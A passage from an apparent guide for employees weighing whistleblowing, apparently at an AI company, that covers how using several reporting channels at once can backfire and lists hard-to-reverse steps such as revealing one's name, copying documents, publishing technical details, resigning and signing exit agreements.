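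Using some channels at the same time can make each less effective. If an employee gives an interview while the board is considering a memo, a private correction becomes less attractive because the company now has to defend its reputation. Going to a journalist and a regulator on the same day also lets the company argue that it dismissed the employee for the interview, which would probably have no legal protection, rather than for the report to the regulator.

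### Steps that cannot be undone

If waiting does not make the harm harder to prevent, it makes sense to take reversible steps first. The following steps are hard or impossible to reverse and deserve particular care:

- **Giving a name.** An anonymous reporter can identify themselves later, but nobody can make the name secret again. Four of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them lost it. Anyone who reports anonymously should therefore plan for the company finding out.
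- **Copying documents out of the company.** Deleting the copies afterwards will not remove the record of the download. A lawyer should decide what the employee may keep before any files leave the building.
- **Publishing technical details.** Prompts that defeat a safeguard may spread within minutes. Someone who does not already agree with the employee should check the material for anything that could help an attacker.
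- **Alerting the people responsible.** If the complaint is about deliberate deception, the regulator should have the evidence before the executive knows about it.
- **Resigning.** The company is unlikely to offer the job back after a public accusation, and it can cut off access to evidence the same day. Any legally protected report should therefore come first.
- **Signing an exit agreement.** A person who has just resigned may be tired and want the matter to be over, which is a bad time to accept lifelong limits on what they can say. They should take the full period the company allows and have their own lawyer read the agreement, even if some of their equity depends on signing it.
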